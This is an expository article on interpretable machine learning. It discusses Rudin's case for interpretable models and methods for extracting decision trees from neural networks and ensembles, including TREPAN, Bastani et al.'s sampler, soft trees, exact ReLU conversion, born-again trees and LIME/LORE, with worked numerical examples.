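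A large set of good models is likely to include a simple one only if simple models can approximate the complex ones. Suppose the network that grants a loan when an odd number of ten conditions hold predicts noisy repayment outcomes correctly 80 percent of the time. A huge number of networks with different weights could express the same rule, but if all combinations of the conditions are equally common, a tree that tests fewer than ten of them on every path does no better than guessing. Rudin also states this condition, and it has to be checked on the data at hand. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* includes one such check. On two of its datasets, most randomly sampled linear models were in the Rashomon set even at a low tolerance, but on the German credit data, a substantial fraction fell outside it even at a high one.

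The Rashomon effect also limits what we can learn about a complex model from a simple one. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) notes that equally good models may give different predictions for the same individual. Two models that are each right on 80 percent of loans can disagree on as many as 40 percent, if they are never both wrong about the same loan. So a simple model could be accurate enough to replace the bank's network but still describe it poorly.

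### Replies to Rudin

That difference matters when the network is already in use or belongs to someone else. A defendant who wants to know why COMPAS gave a high score cannot find out from the three-rule list, however accurate it is, because the list did not produce the score. An auditor with the same question needs a model trained to predict the COMPAS score, such as the one Tan and colleagues built.

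Rudin proposes changing what organisations may deploy. One proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, which would require the deployer to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. An optimal-tree algorithm can prove that no tree of a given size fits the training data better, but no algorithm can do this for every kind of readable model, so the reporting rule is the easiest to enforce. None of these proposals explains the decisions a black box has already made.

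Watson and colleagues accept that some decisions are high-stakes but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue, as cited in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. The kidney study shows how the choice of model can affect recommendations. Pollack and colleagues combined their tree with 80 rules taken from the random forest, and used them only when the statistical uncertainty could not change the recommendation. The rules settled 93.5 percent of cases and XGBoost handled the rest. Of 2,738 discarded kidneys below the usual cut-off for high risk, the combined system would have recommended 1,920 for faster placement outside the normal waiting-list order, compared with 2,079 for XGBoost alone.

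For those 159 kidneys, the hospitals would get 113 rules that doctors could review one by one. In a trial audit, a language-model agent compared the rules with medical research and proposed reversing eight of them. Six of those concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys may do better than past refusals suggest. The 2,079 figure comes from a model trained on those same refusals, so a higher score may not mean better outcomes for patients.

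Rudin's premise about accuracy applies to data with meaningful features, which images and text usually lack. A test such as "is pixel 4,012 darker than 0.3?" would mean nothing to a reader. For images, Rudin instead proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and classifies by the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were built from, but they are still neural networks, and their measure of similarity is also learned.

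A tree extracted from a network can be more accurate than one learned from the data alone, as Craven and Shavlik found with TREPAN. The network can smooth out noise in the training labels and label as many new cases as the tree needs. Tanna and colleagues found a similar effect in larger models, where training XGBoost on a foundation model's predictions raised its mean AUC from 0.872 to 0.882. Those XGBoost models were ensembles of 300 trees, which nobody could read, so the result shows only that learning from another model can help. The XGBoost models that learned from the weakest of the four foundation models did worse than ordinary XGBoost, and learning from a foundation model also made the result worse on one dataset with 1,558 features.

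This last reply is compatible with Rudin's conclusion. If the bank extracts a tree, finds it accurate and uses it to make lending decisions, the tree becomes an interpretable model used directly rather than a surrogate, and the bank can discard the network it came from. Rudin accepts this kind of use of black boxes during development.

### When each choice is better

For a new decision based on tabular data, an organisation should try a simple model first. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring what a more complex one adds. A fair trial would score an optimal tree, an additive model and a tree extracted from the best black box against true outcomes on new cases. If the best of the three comes close enough to the black box's accuracy for the purpose, the organisation should use it directly.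 A gap of two percentage points may be trivial for a shop's mailing list but unacceptable for a cancer test, where errors do more harm.

A surrogate is the better choice when people need to understand a particular black box, for example because a court already relies on it or a developer wants to find its faults. It is also reasonable when the black box is clearly more accurate than a simple model and people need an overview of its behaviour, as long as nobody presents the tree's path as the reason for an individual decision. Where most cases are easy, a hybrid like the one for kidneys can use readable rules for those cases and the black box for the rest.

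Using a simple model such as a decision tree directly removes the question of fidelity, because there is no other model for the tree to match. People may still not understand the tree, however. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of public-policy decisions in which interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes.

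## Extracting a decision tree by querying the network

Anyone who needs to explain a network already in use has to grow a tree from its outputs. The quickest way is to fit an ordinary tree to the network's outputs for the training data, as *ReasonX* does. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, call this "oracle coaching". They compared twelve methods for explaining random forests on 67 datasets, and for classification an ordinary CART tree fitted this way was a useful alternative to the strongest method. But relabelling the training data adds no new cases, and the number of cases available for each split falls quickly as the tree grows.

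### Why trees run short of data

A tree algorithm starts with all the training cases at the root, and each test divides them into smaller groups. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease data covers 303 patients. They held back a different tenth for testing in each of ten rounds, which left about 273 patients for training. If every test splits its group in half, a node four levels below the root receives about 17 patients, and a node at the next level receives eight or nine.

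In groups this small, irrelevant features can look useful by chance. Suppose eight patients reach a node, four from each class, and the data contain 50 irrelevant yes/no features that are as likely to be yes as no. Each feature has a 1 in 128 chance of separating the two classes perfectly. The chance that at least one does is $1 - (127/128)^{50}$, or about 32 percent, and the algorithm would then put a meaningless test in the tree.

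A network can label any input, including made-up patients, so an extraction algorithm can use it as an oracle. To choose the test at a node, the algorithm generates a thousand patients who would reach that node and uses the network's diagnoses of all of them. No doctor has to check those diagnoses, because the tree is supposed to match the network even when the network is wrong.

Labeling every possible input is usually infeasible, so an extraction algorithm must select which inputs to generate. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in 1995, selects them separately for each node of the tree.

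### How TREPAN works

A trepan is a surgical saw for opening skulls, and according to Craven the name also stands for "Trees parroting networks". The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pass the training cases through the network, replace their true answers with the network's, and place them all in a single leaf.
2. Take the leaf with the highest priority.
3. If too few training cases reach that leaf, generate more and label them with the network.
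4. Choose a test, and turn the leaf into an internal node with two new leaves.
5. Check whether the cases at either new leaf are uniform enough for it to stay a leaf.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the tree reaches its size limit or there is nothing left to split.

The cases generated in step 3 must satisfy every test on the path to the leaf. In the loan tree, only applicants with a clean credit history and an income below 30,000 reach the question about a second earner. To generate such an applicant, TREPAN sets the history to clean, draws an income from the part of the income distribution below 30,000, and draws the other features without restriction. It estimates the distributions from the training data. For a feature with a few separate values, it uses their frequencies, and for a numerical feature, it centers a small bell curve on each observed value and averages the curves.

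Because TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, it can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 25 years in the same job. The version in Craven's thesis reduces this problem by using a statistical test to check whether the feature distributions at a node differ from those higher up the tree. If they do, it re-estimates them from the training cases at that node. For example, long careers are rare among applicants under 25, so TREPAN would seldom generate one at a node for that age group.

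The priority in step 2 is

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at leaf $N$, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that reach this leaf and get the wrong answer there, so it is also the most that splitting the leaf could add to the tree's overall fidelity.

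Suppose one leaf has a reach of 0.40 and a fidelity of 0.90, while another has a reach of 0.10 and a fidelity of 0.50. The first scores 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 and the second 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. TREPAN splits the second leaf first, although only a quarter as many cases reach it. Out of 1,000 cases, the tree disagrees with the network on 50 at the second leaf and 40 at the first. The order matters because the tree's size is limited. An ordinary algorithm that splits every leaf until its cases run out would produce the same tree in any order.

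TREPAN chooses which leaf to split by how much splitting it could increase fidelity. It then chooses the test for that leaf using a standard measure of information, which is higher the better the test separates cases that get different answers from the network. Li and colleagues instead describe TREPAN as choosing its tests by how much they could increase fidelity.

TREPAN can combine several conditions in an $m$-of-$n$ test, which passes when at least $m$ of its $n$ conditions hold. For example, a bank might lend to anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a clean history, an income of 30,000 or more, and a second earner. TREPAN can express this rule in one node, whereas a tree that tests one condition at a time needs five internal nodes.

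To find such a test, TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others one at a time, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one. It could reach the bank's rule from "clean history" in two steps, first adding the income condition and raising $m$ to two, so that both are required, then adding the second earner and keeping $m$ at two. The thesis version keeps the two best candidates at each stage instead of one and rejects any addition that does not significantly change how the test divides the cases.

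These tests make it harder to generate cases, because a path may require "at least one of these" without specifying which. TREPAN picks conditions at random, favouring more likely ones, and makes them true until the test is satisfied. The resulting cases do not quite follow the joint distribution of the features given the path, although Craven writes that they do. Suppose a path requires at least one of two independent conditions, each true half the time. A third of the cases that meet this requirement meet both conditions. TREPAN makes one condition true and draws the other freely, so half of its generated cases meet both.

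There are two stopping rules. The local rule keeps a node as a leaf if, with high probability, nearly all the cases that reach it get the same answer from the network. As long as every case so far has received the same answer, TREPAN generates more until it has

$$m_L = \frac{z^2 (1 - \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

cases, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions it tolerates and $z$ depends on the required certainty. With 5 percent exceptions and 95 percent certainty, the settings of the 1995 experiments, $z$ is 1.645 and 52 unanimous cases are enough. A single different answer among them makes the node a candidate for splitting.

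The global rule is a limit on the number of internal nodes, which the user sets based on how large a tree people can be expected to read. In the thesis version, TREPAN also merges branches that end in the same answer, which shortens the tree without changing its output.

### TREPAN's results

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters in DNA, recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a widely used tree algorithm, which they trained on the true answers. TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test in a tree. In the table, accuracy and fidelity are percentages of test cases, and tree sizes are averages over several rounds.

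| | Heart | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| C4.5 internal nodes | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| TREPAN internal nodes | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Conditions in TREPAN's tests | 20.8 | 23.8 | 36.0 | 20.8 |

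On all four tasks, the trees extracted from the networks were more accurate than the C4.5 trees trained on the true labels. The difference was statistically significant on every task except promoters. The networks were more accurate than both kinds of tree.

TREPAN's trees had fewer nodes than C4.5's, but the node count overstates their simplicity because one TREPAN node can hold several conditions. C4.5 has one condition per node, and its promoter tree had less than half as many conditions as TREPAN's. Craven and Shavlik concluded from the two counts that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones. They had said that comprehensibility was hard to measure and used size in its place, so their conclusion is about the size of the trees, not how well readers understood them. Craven defends the substitution by citing psychological studies in which people preferred simple concepts, but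 that preference does not show that people can use a tree with a dozen m-of-n tests.

The fidelity figures also lack a baseline, because the paper does not report how often the C4.5 trees agreed with the networks. On the voting data, the network was right on 92.2 percent of cases and C4.5 on 89.2 percent, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from 81.4 to 97 percent of cases. TREPAN's 95.9 percent might therefore be a large improvement on an ordinary tree or none at all.

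Craven later tested more directly whether the queries help by running TREPAN on six tasks with and without generated cases. The version without them had only the relabelled training data. Its fidelity was lower on heart disease, promoters and a task about word stress in English. The two versions differed little on voting or on protein coding, where the training sets were very large. On the remaining task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the version without queries did considerably better. Many of the telephone features depend on each other, but TREPAN drew them separately and so generated misleading cases. Querying is therefore most useful when real data are scarce and the algorithm can generate realistic cases.

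In his main experiments, Craven used 10,000 cases per node and allowed up to 31 internal nodes. Fidelity on the six tasks ranged from 89.1 percent, on promoters, to 96.8 percent. The promoters result was up from 85.7 percent in the earlier paper, but the average tree grew from 23.8 conditions to 105.5. It had about 12 internal nodes, so each test averaged roughly nine conditions.

The thesis also applies TREPAN to a network with 47 inputs that controlled elevators by deciding whether a car should stop or continue. The extracted tree had only four internal nodes and 14 conditions. The tree agreed with the network in 89.4 percent of test situations under the traffic pattern used for extraction, and in 90.8 and 91.9 percent under two other patterns. When they disagreed, the network usually gave the two actions similar scores, so the disagreements were less of a problem than if they had been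 on the network's clearest decisions.

### Sampling from a fitted distribution

The algorithm that Bastani and colleagues published in 2017 also labels generated cases with the black box and splits the most promising leaf first. It uses only single-feature tests. It differs mainly in how it generates cases and in what its authors could prove about the resulting tree.

Before growing the tree, TREPAN fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. This model treats the data as a set of overlapping clusters, with a separate bell curve for each feature in each cluster. Features are independent within a cluster but can be correlated across the whole dataset. For example, one cluster might contain young applicants with low incomes and another older applicants with high incomes. If TREPAN drew age and income separately from the overall data, it would generate young applicants with high incomes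 much more often than the mixture does.

Every test has the form "income is at most 30,000", so the path to a leaf sets at most a lower limit $s_i$ and an upper limit $t_i$ for each feature $i$. To sample inside this region, the algorithm first picks a cluster $j$ with probability proportional to

$$w_j \prod_i \bigl( F_{ji}(t_i) - F_{ji}(s_i) \bigr)$$

Here $w_j$ is the cluster's share of the data, and $F_{ji}(z)$ is the share of its bell curve for feature $i$ that lies below $z$. Multiplying the differences for all the features gives the share of the cluster that lies inside the region. The algorithm then draws a value for each feature from the part of the chosen cluster's bell curve that lies between the region's limits for that feature.

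Suppose two clusters each hold half of the applicants. Incomes in one have a mean of 20,000 and a standard deviation of 5,000, and incomes in the other have a mean of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. A leaf for incomes up to 30,000 covers 97.7 percent of the poorer cluster and 15.9 percent of the richer one, so the algorithm draws 86 percent of the leaf's cases from the poorer cluster and 14 percent from the richer.

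An older method, the born-again trees of Breiman and Shang (1996), uses rejection sampling instead. It generates cases from the whole distribution and throws away those that do not reach the leaf. If one case in 200 reaches a deep leaf, it takes about 200,000 draws to get 1,000 usable cases. Bastani and colleagues used this method as a baseline and found that it could not generate enough new cases deep in the tree. (Vidal and Ferry use the name "born-again trees" for something else, the single trees of Vidal and Schiffer that reproduce an ensemble exactly.)

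To compare tests, the algorithm measures how mixed the network's answers are at each node. For a node that cases reach by satisfying the conditions $C$, this impurity is

$$H(C) = \Pr[C] \left( 1 - \sum_y \Pr[f(x) = y \mid C]^2 \right)$$

The bracket, known as the Gini impurity, is the chance that two random cases at the node get different answers from the network $f$. The gain from testing whether feature $x_i$ is at most $t$ is the impurity of the node minus that of its two children:

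$$G(i,t) = H(C) - H(C \wedge x_i \leq t) - H(C \wedge x_i > t)$$

At a root where the network grants half of the loans and refuses half, the Gini impurity is $1 - (0.5^2 + 0.5^2) = 0.5$. If a test splits the cases into equal halves, one with 90 percent grants and the other with 10 percent, each half has an impurity of $1 - (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.18$. Their weighted average is also 0.18, so the gain is 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. The same split at a leaf that only a tenth of all cases reach would gain a tenth as much, 0.032.

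The algorithm always splits the leaf with the highest gain, which measures how much the best available test would help. TREPAN instead prioritizes leaves by how many mismatches they have, so it would split a leaf with many mismatches early even if no single test could reduce them, whereas this algorithm would split it late.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Bastani and colleagues proved that with enough generated cases their tree approaches what they call the exact greedy tree, $T^*$. This is the tree that the same algorithm would grow if it could measure every gain exactly. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a number $n$ of cases per split such that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the extracted tree $\hat{T}$ satisfies

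$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}[\hat{T}(x) = T^*(x)] \geq 1 - \epsilon$$

The proof assumes that the fitted distribution $\mathcal{P}$ has a continuous, bounded density on a limited range, and that each node has a unique best test and each leaf has a unique best answer.

This inequality does not involve the network. If the exact greedy tree with 16 leaves agrees with the network on 80 percent of cases, more queries will only bring the extracted tree's fidelity close to 80 percent. Raising it further would require a larger tree or a different kind of test. A greedy tree also may not be the best tree of its size. Finding an optimal tree is NP-complete, as *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* notes, which is why most practical algorithms build a greedy one instead.

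The theorem also does not specify how large $n$ has to be, and it applies to agreement on generated cases. If the mixture of Gaussians fits the real applicants poorly, the two trees could agree on almost all generated cases but differ more often on real ones.

The assumption of unique best tests excludes some networks. Suppose a network grants a loan when exactly one of two conditions holds and refuses it otherwise. If the conditions are independent and each is true half the time, testing either one alone gives no gain. Unless some other feature is related to the answer, all the tests tie at zero gain, so the theorem does not apply and the algorithm stops without splitting.

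The extracted trees matched their models better than ordinary CART trees did in all twelve comparisons of this kind that Bastani and colleagues report. The table shows the five that involve neural networks. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the fraction of the tree's positive answers that the network also gives with the fraction of the network's positive answers that the tree reproduces. For numerical predictions, the table gives the mean squared difference between the tree and the network.

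| Dataset | Measure of fidelity | Extracted tree | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | F1 (higher is better) | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | F1 (higher is better) | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | F1 (higher is better) | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | Squared difference (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | Squared difference (lower is better) | 4.27 | 5.10 |

Some of the differences are small, and the figures have no error margins. For random forests, the advantage in F1 ranged from 0.003 on the dermatology dataset to 0.082 on the prostate cancer dataset, which has only 97 patients.

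The researchers also extracted trees from the random forest for diabetes risk, which was trained on 404 patients with 384 features each. Their trees had higher fidelity than both CART and born-again trees at every size they tried. They then tested how well 46 graduate students could read one of the extracted trees. The forest predicted diabetes poorly, with an F1 of 0.24 against the true outcomes, so even a perfectly faithful tree would have reproduced its poor predictions.

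### Choosing the queries, the size and the tests

Extracting a tree requires choosing a source of cases for the network to label. Real cases without known outcomes are the best source if there are enough of them. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, so it can't use them to train a network on repayment. But the network can still label them, and their features occur in realistic combinations.

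If there are too few real cases, the next best choice is to generate cases that resemble them. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, copy a real case, add a little random noise to its numbers and occasionally switch a category to a neighbouring one. This preserves more of the links between features than drawing each feature separately, so it should be safer for data like the telephone faults.

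Sampling evenly from all possible inputs is usually worse. When Craven tried it with TREPAN, fidelity on real test cases fell considerably on three of six tasks, because the tree used its nodes on regions where hardly any cases occur. Re-estimating the distributions at individual nodes made almost no difference on any task. Sampling evenly makes sense for someone who wants the tree to match the network equally well on all inputs, including very unusual ones.

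A narrower purpose may require more queries in one region. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) presents a method for finding changes to an optimisation problem that would give its solution a desired property. The method solves a sample of altered problems, labels each as a success or failure, samples again around the successes, and then fits the tree. A bank interested in borderline applicants could send the network more cases with scores near 0.5, although the resulting tree might describe typical applicants less well.

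The right number of queries depends on what people will do with the tree. Bastani and colleagues used 1,000 per split for the 384 diabetes features and 200 per split for a controller with four inputs that balances a pole on a cart. Lu and Lee (2022) proved in *Distillation Decision Tree* that with $n$ queries, the threshold in a single test approaches its ideal value at a rate of $1/n$, under conditions that include evenly distributed queries and a unique best threshold. Ten times as many queries therefore reduce the threshold's error to about a tenth.

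Choosing reliably between two tests takes many more queries when they are almost equally good. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the number required grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two gains, so halving the difference quadruples the number. In a simulation, they trained a random forest on data produced by a nearly tree-shaped rule. With at most 10,000 queries per node, the extracted trees agreed with the forest on about 95 percent of cases, and raising the limit to a million hardly improved this. But 100 repeated extractions all produced the same tree only when the limit was a million. A few thousand queries per node may therefore be enough to imitate a model, but not to justify treating the tree's particular tests as facts about the model.

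Limiting a tree's size makes it easier to read but can lower its fidelity to the network. TREPAN adds one internal node at a time, so it produces a series of trees, each extending the one before, from which the user can choose. Craven had the algorithm choose the tree with the highest fidelity on held-out cases. On the word-stress task, however, fidelity kept rising with size, so this rule alone would favour trees too large to read. When he grew the trees a whole level at a time instead, fidelity was about the same at a given size, so the main benefit of splitting the best leaf first is the finer choice of sizes.

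Sometimes the tree's intended use determines how deep it can be. Zhou and colleagues extracted a tree from a random forest that screened people for severe depression using an 88-item questionnaire. They limited the tree to five levels so that nobody would have to answer more than five questions, and it still agreed with the forest on about 90 percent of cases.

The last choice is the type of test. Craven compared TREPAN with a version limited to one condition per test, and on most tasks the m-of-n trees had higher fidelity for the same number of nodes. On promoters, a single m-of-n node matched the network better than much larger trees with ordinary tests. *X-TREPAN* mentions a version with "or" tests, in which any one condition is enough. According to Li and colleagues, m-of-n tests make TREPAN harder to apply to data with many features, and several later algorithms returned to ordinary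 tests. One kept TREPAN's way of generating cases but passed them to CART. Trepan Reloaded kept the original framework and used an ontology, a formal map of concepts, to favour more general concepts in the tests.

Even with ordinary tests, how an algorithm chooses them can affect which features appear in the tree. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that CART tends to favour features with many possible thresholds, since each threshold is another chance to find a high gain. So income, with hundreds of thresholds, has an advantage over a yes/no question about a second earner. CTree, another algorithm in their comparison, reduces this bias by using a significance test to choose the feature before looking for a threshold.

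Craven counted nodes when comparing test types, which favours m-of-n tests because a node with nine conditions counts the same as a node with one. A fairer comparison would extract both kinds of tree from the same network and measure their fidelity at the same total number of conditions.

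## Soft, exact and local trees, and trees for images and text

A single test in one of TREPAN's trees can combine several conditions. Each test in a soft tree weighs all the features at once, and a case can go partly down both branches.

### Soft trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, gave each inner node $i$ a list of weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, which they call a filter, and a bias $b_i$. The probability that a case $\mathbf{x}$ takes the right-hand branch is

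$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same logistic curve that squashes the sums inside a neural network, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the decision is. Suppose a node looks only at income in thousands, with a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −15, so that the sum is zero at an income of 30,000. With $\beta = 1$, an applicant who earns 32,000 goes right with probability 0.73, and one who earns 40,000 with probability 0.99. Raising $\beta$ to 5 gives 0.99 for the first applicant too.

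The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along the path to it. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, such as 90 percent "grant" and 10 percent "refuse".

This softness lets the tree learn the way a network does. In an ordinary tree, a tiny change to a threshold usually sends every case down the same path as before, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. In a soft tree, every change to a weight alters the output slightly. Frosst and Hinton could therefore fix the size of the tree in advance and adjust all its nodes together, instead of choosing one test at a time. For a case with target probabilities $T_k$, training minimises

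$$L(\mathbf{x}) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(\mathbf{x}) \sum_k T_k \log Q_k^{\ell}$$

where $P^{\ell}$ is the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$ and $Q_k^{\ell}$ is that leaf's probability for class $k$. (The paper prints an extra logarithm around the whole sum. This must be a slip, since the sum is never positive.)

The tree's training targets can come from the network. The true label of a handwritten 3 is just "3", but a network might give 0.90 to 3, 0.08 to 8 and 0.02 to 5, which also shows that this 3 looks a little like an 8. Frosst and Hinton trained on a mixture of the true labels and the network's probabilities. They also penalised nodes that sent nearly every case the same way, because the logistic curve is almost flat there and training gets stuck.

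On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21 percent of test images correctly. A soft tree with eight levels reached at most 94.45 percent when trained on the true labels and 96.76 percent when trained with the network's help, closing about half of the gap. In recognising capital letters from simple measurements, help from networks that scored 95.9 percent raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 percent, closing only about a sixth of the gap.

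These figures are accuracies. Frosst and Hinton meant the tree to replace the network, so they had less need to report fidelity. Given the two MNIST accuracies, the tree and the network disagree on between 2.45 and 4.03 percent of the images, so the tree's fidelity is between about 96.0 and 97.6 percent.

The filters are harder to read than the tests in an ordinary tree. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each filter has 784 weights. Some filters make sense when drawn as pictures. At one node where only 3 and 8 are still likely, the filter responds to ink in the two places where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. That filter comes from a tree with four levels and 15 filters. The tree with eight levels has 255 filters, and following one image through it means interpreting eight of them. On loan applications, a filter would be a list of weights for income, loan size and the other inputs, with no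 picture to help. Frosst and Hinton concentrated on spatial data for this reason, and they did not test whether people could read the filters.

A soft tree can also predict by averaging the outputs of all its leaves, weighted by each leaf's probability. This was slightly more accurate on MNIST, but every filter in the tree then contributes to every prediction. Frosst and Hinton used the single most probable leaf instead, so that one path through the tree explains each prediction.

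Distillation also works for trees with ordinary tests. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) trained such trees on the outputs of an MNIST network, and at every depth they were more accurate than trees trained on the labels. It limited the trees to ten levels on the grounds that deeper ones are too hard to understand. That limit is generous, since a full tree with ten levels has 1,024 leaves.

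### Converting a network or a forest exactly

All these trees learn from a network's outputs, so training them requires suitable inputs for the network. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) show what can go wrong without them. They queried a network that predicts credit-card default with random inputs, and the extracted tree predicted "no default" whenever last month's payment exceeded 373,000, whatever the client's payment history. They instead propose a second network that takes the first network's weights as input and outputs an ordinary or soft tree. This second network learns from many networks trained on artificial data. They say soft trees usually have higher fidelity than ordinary ones but are more complex.

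A tree predicted in this way is still an approximation. For one common kind of network, whose hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), the weights determine a tree that matches the network on every input. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is multiplication and addition, so the output is a linear formula in the inputs. The formula changes when a unit switches on or off, so the network is piecewise linear, and a tree can find the right piece by testing the units one after another.

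Here is an invented network with two hidden units, with amounts in thousands. The first unit outputs income minus 20, or 0 if that is negative. The second outputs the loan minus the income, or 0 if that is negative. The network grants the loan when the first output is larger than the second. The equivalent tree is:

```
Income above 20?
├─ no  → refuse
└─ yes → Loan larger than income?
         ├─ no  → grant
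         └─ yes → 2 × income − loan above 20?
                  ├─ yes → grant
                  └─ no  → refuse
```

An applicant with an income of 24 who wants to borrow 26 gets the loan, because 48 − 26 = 22. For a loan of 30, the result is 18 and the answer is "refuse". The last test combines the two units' formulas and is already harder to put into words than the other two.

*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) automates this conversion for networks with any number of hidden layers. The resulting tree has one level of tests for each hidden unit, so a network with $n$ hidden units can need up to $2^n$ leaves to cover every on-off pattern.

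Often many of the patterns cannot occur. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches along a straight line in the plane. The $k$-th line crosses at most $k-1$ earlier lines, so it adds at most $k$ regions. Ten units therefore cut the plane into at most

$$1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 56$$

regions, far fewer than $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A hundred units give at most 5,051. But the saving depends on having few inputs. With ten inputs, ten units can produce all 1,024 patterns, and for a hundred units the general ceiling is about $10^{30}$.

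On 16 benchmark datasets, Nguyen and colleagues converted networks with ten hidden units and pruned the results. The average tree had between 10 and 81 leaves, depending on the dataset, which is a manageable number. The difficulty lies in the individual rules. One of their tasks was to decide from the red, green and blue values of a patch of a photograph whether it shows human skin. A rule from an ordinary tree extracted from the network has three tests: blue above 92, green at most 157 and red above 231. A rule from the exact tree has eleven inequalities, such as

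$$-0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > -5.23$$

Nguyen and colleagues concede that such a rule is less interpretable and suggest drawing the region it describes on a colour map. This works because there are only three features.

The exact trees for the skin task kept the networks' average accuracy of 94.4 percent, while the ordinary extracted trees fell to 86.8 percent. An ordinary tree trained directly on the data was 99.9 percent accurate, so there was no reason to use the networks for this task or to convert them into trees.

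Exact conversion is also possible for ensembles of trees, whose tests are already simple. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) collect every threshold that a random forest uses. These thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and the forest gives the same answer everywhere inside a box. The algorithm then finds the smallest tree that gives the forest's answer in every box, solving small regions first and reusing the solutions in larger ones.

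The number of boxes grows quickly, and ten features with nine thresholds each make ten billion. The problem is NP-hard, and in experiments by Vidal and colleagues the computing time grew exponentially with the number of features. Vidal and Ferry point out that such problems can still be solved in practice. On six datasets with 7 to 17 original features, finding the tree with the fewest levels took about seven seconds on average, and the one with the fewest leaves about four minutes.

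These forests were small, with ten trees of at most three levels and about 51 leaves in total. The exact single trees averaged 567 leaves when the algorithm minimised depth and 227 when it minimised leaves. On the breast-cancer data, even the tree with the fewest leaves had about 890. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) also warns that such a tree can grow too large to interpret.

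Much of this size comes from cases that never occur, such as pregnant men, because an exact tree must reproduce the forest's answers for them too. Vidal and colleagues removed every split that had no training cases on one side. This reduced the average tree to 33 leaves, while accuracy fell only from 80.4 to 80.3 percent. The pruned trees are small enough to read, but they are no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input.

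### Trees around a single case

A network that is too complicated for one small tree may still behave simply near one applicant. LIME, which fits a small surrogate to the network's outputs on slightly altered copies of one case, takes advantage of this. It gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original. In symbols, the explanation of a case $x$ is

$$\arg\min_{g \in G} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

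where $L$ measures the mismatch between the surrogate $g$ and the network $f$, $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and $\pi_x$ is the weighting. A usual choice for a copy at distance $d$ is $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$. A copy at distance $\sigma$ then counts 0.37 as much as the original, and one at twice that distance only 0.02. The user has to choose $\sigma$, and a different choice can produce a different explanation.

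The standard version of LIME fits a linear model. A tree can express that a second earner matters only when income is low, which a linear model of the original features cannot. LORE, another local method, fits a tree to the neighbourhood of a case and reports the rule that the case follows and changes that would reverse the outcome. The leaf can also indicate how far to trust the rule. *ReasonX* defines a leaf's fidelity as the share of its cases for which the black box gave the same answer as the leaf.

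In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) combine LIME with soft tests. They fit an ordinary tree to the altered copies, rewrite it as a small neural network with softened splits, and fine-tune that network on the black box's outputs. They compared this surrogate with a linear model and an ordinary tree, using each to explain a network with four hidden layers. They measure fidelity by $R^2$, the proportion of variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. A perfect match scores 1 and a surrogate that always gives the average output scores 0, so these scores cannot be compared with percentages of agreement.

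| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
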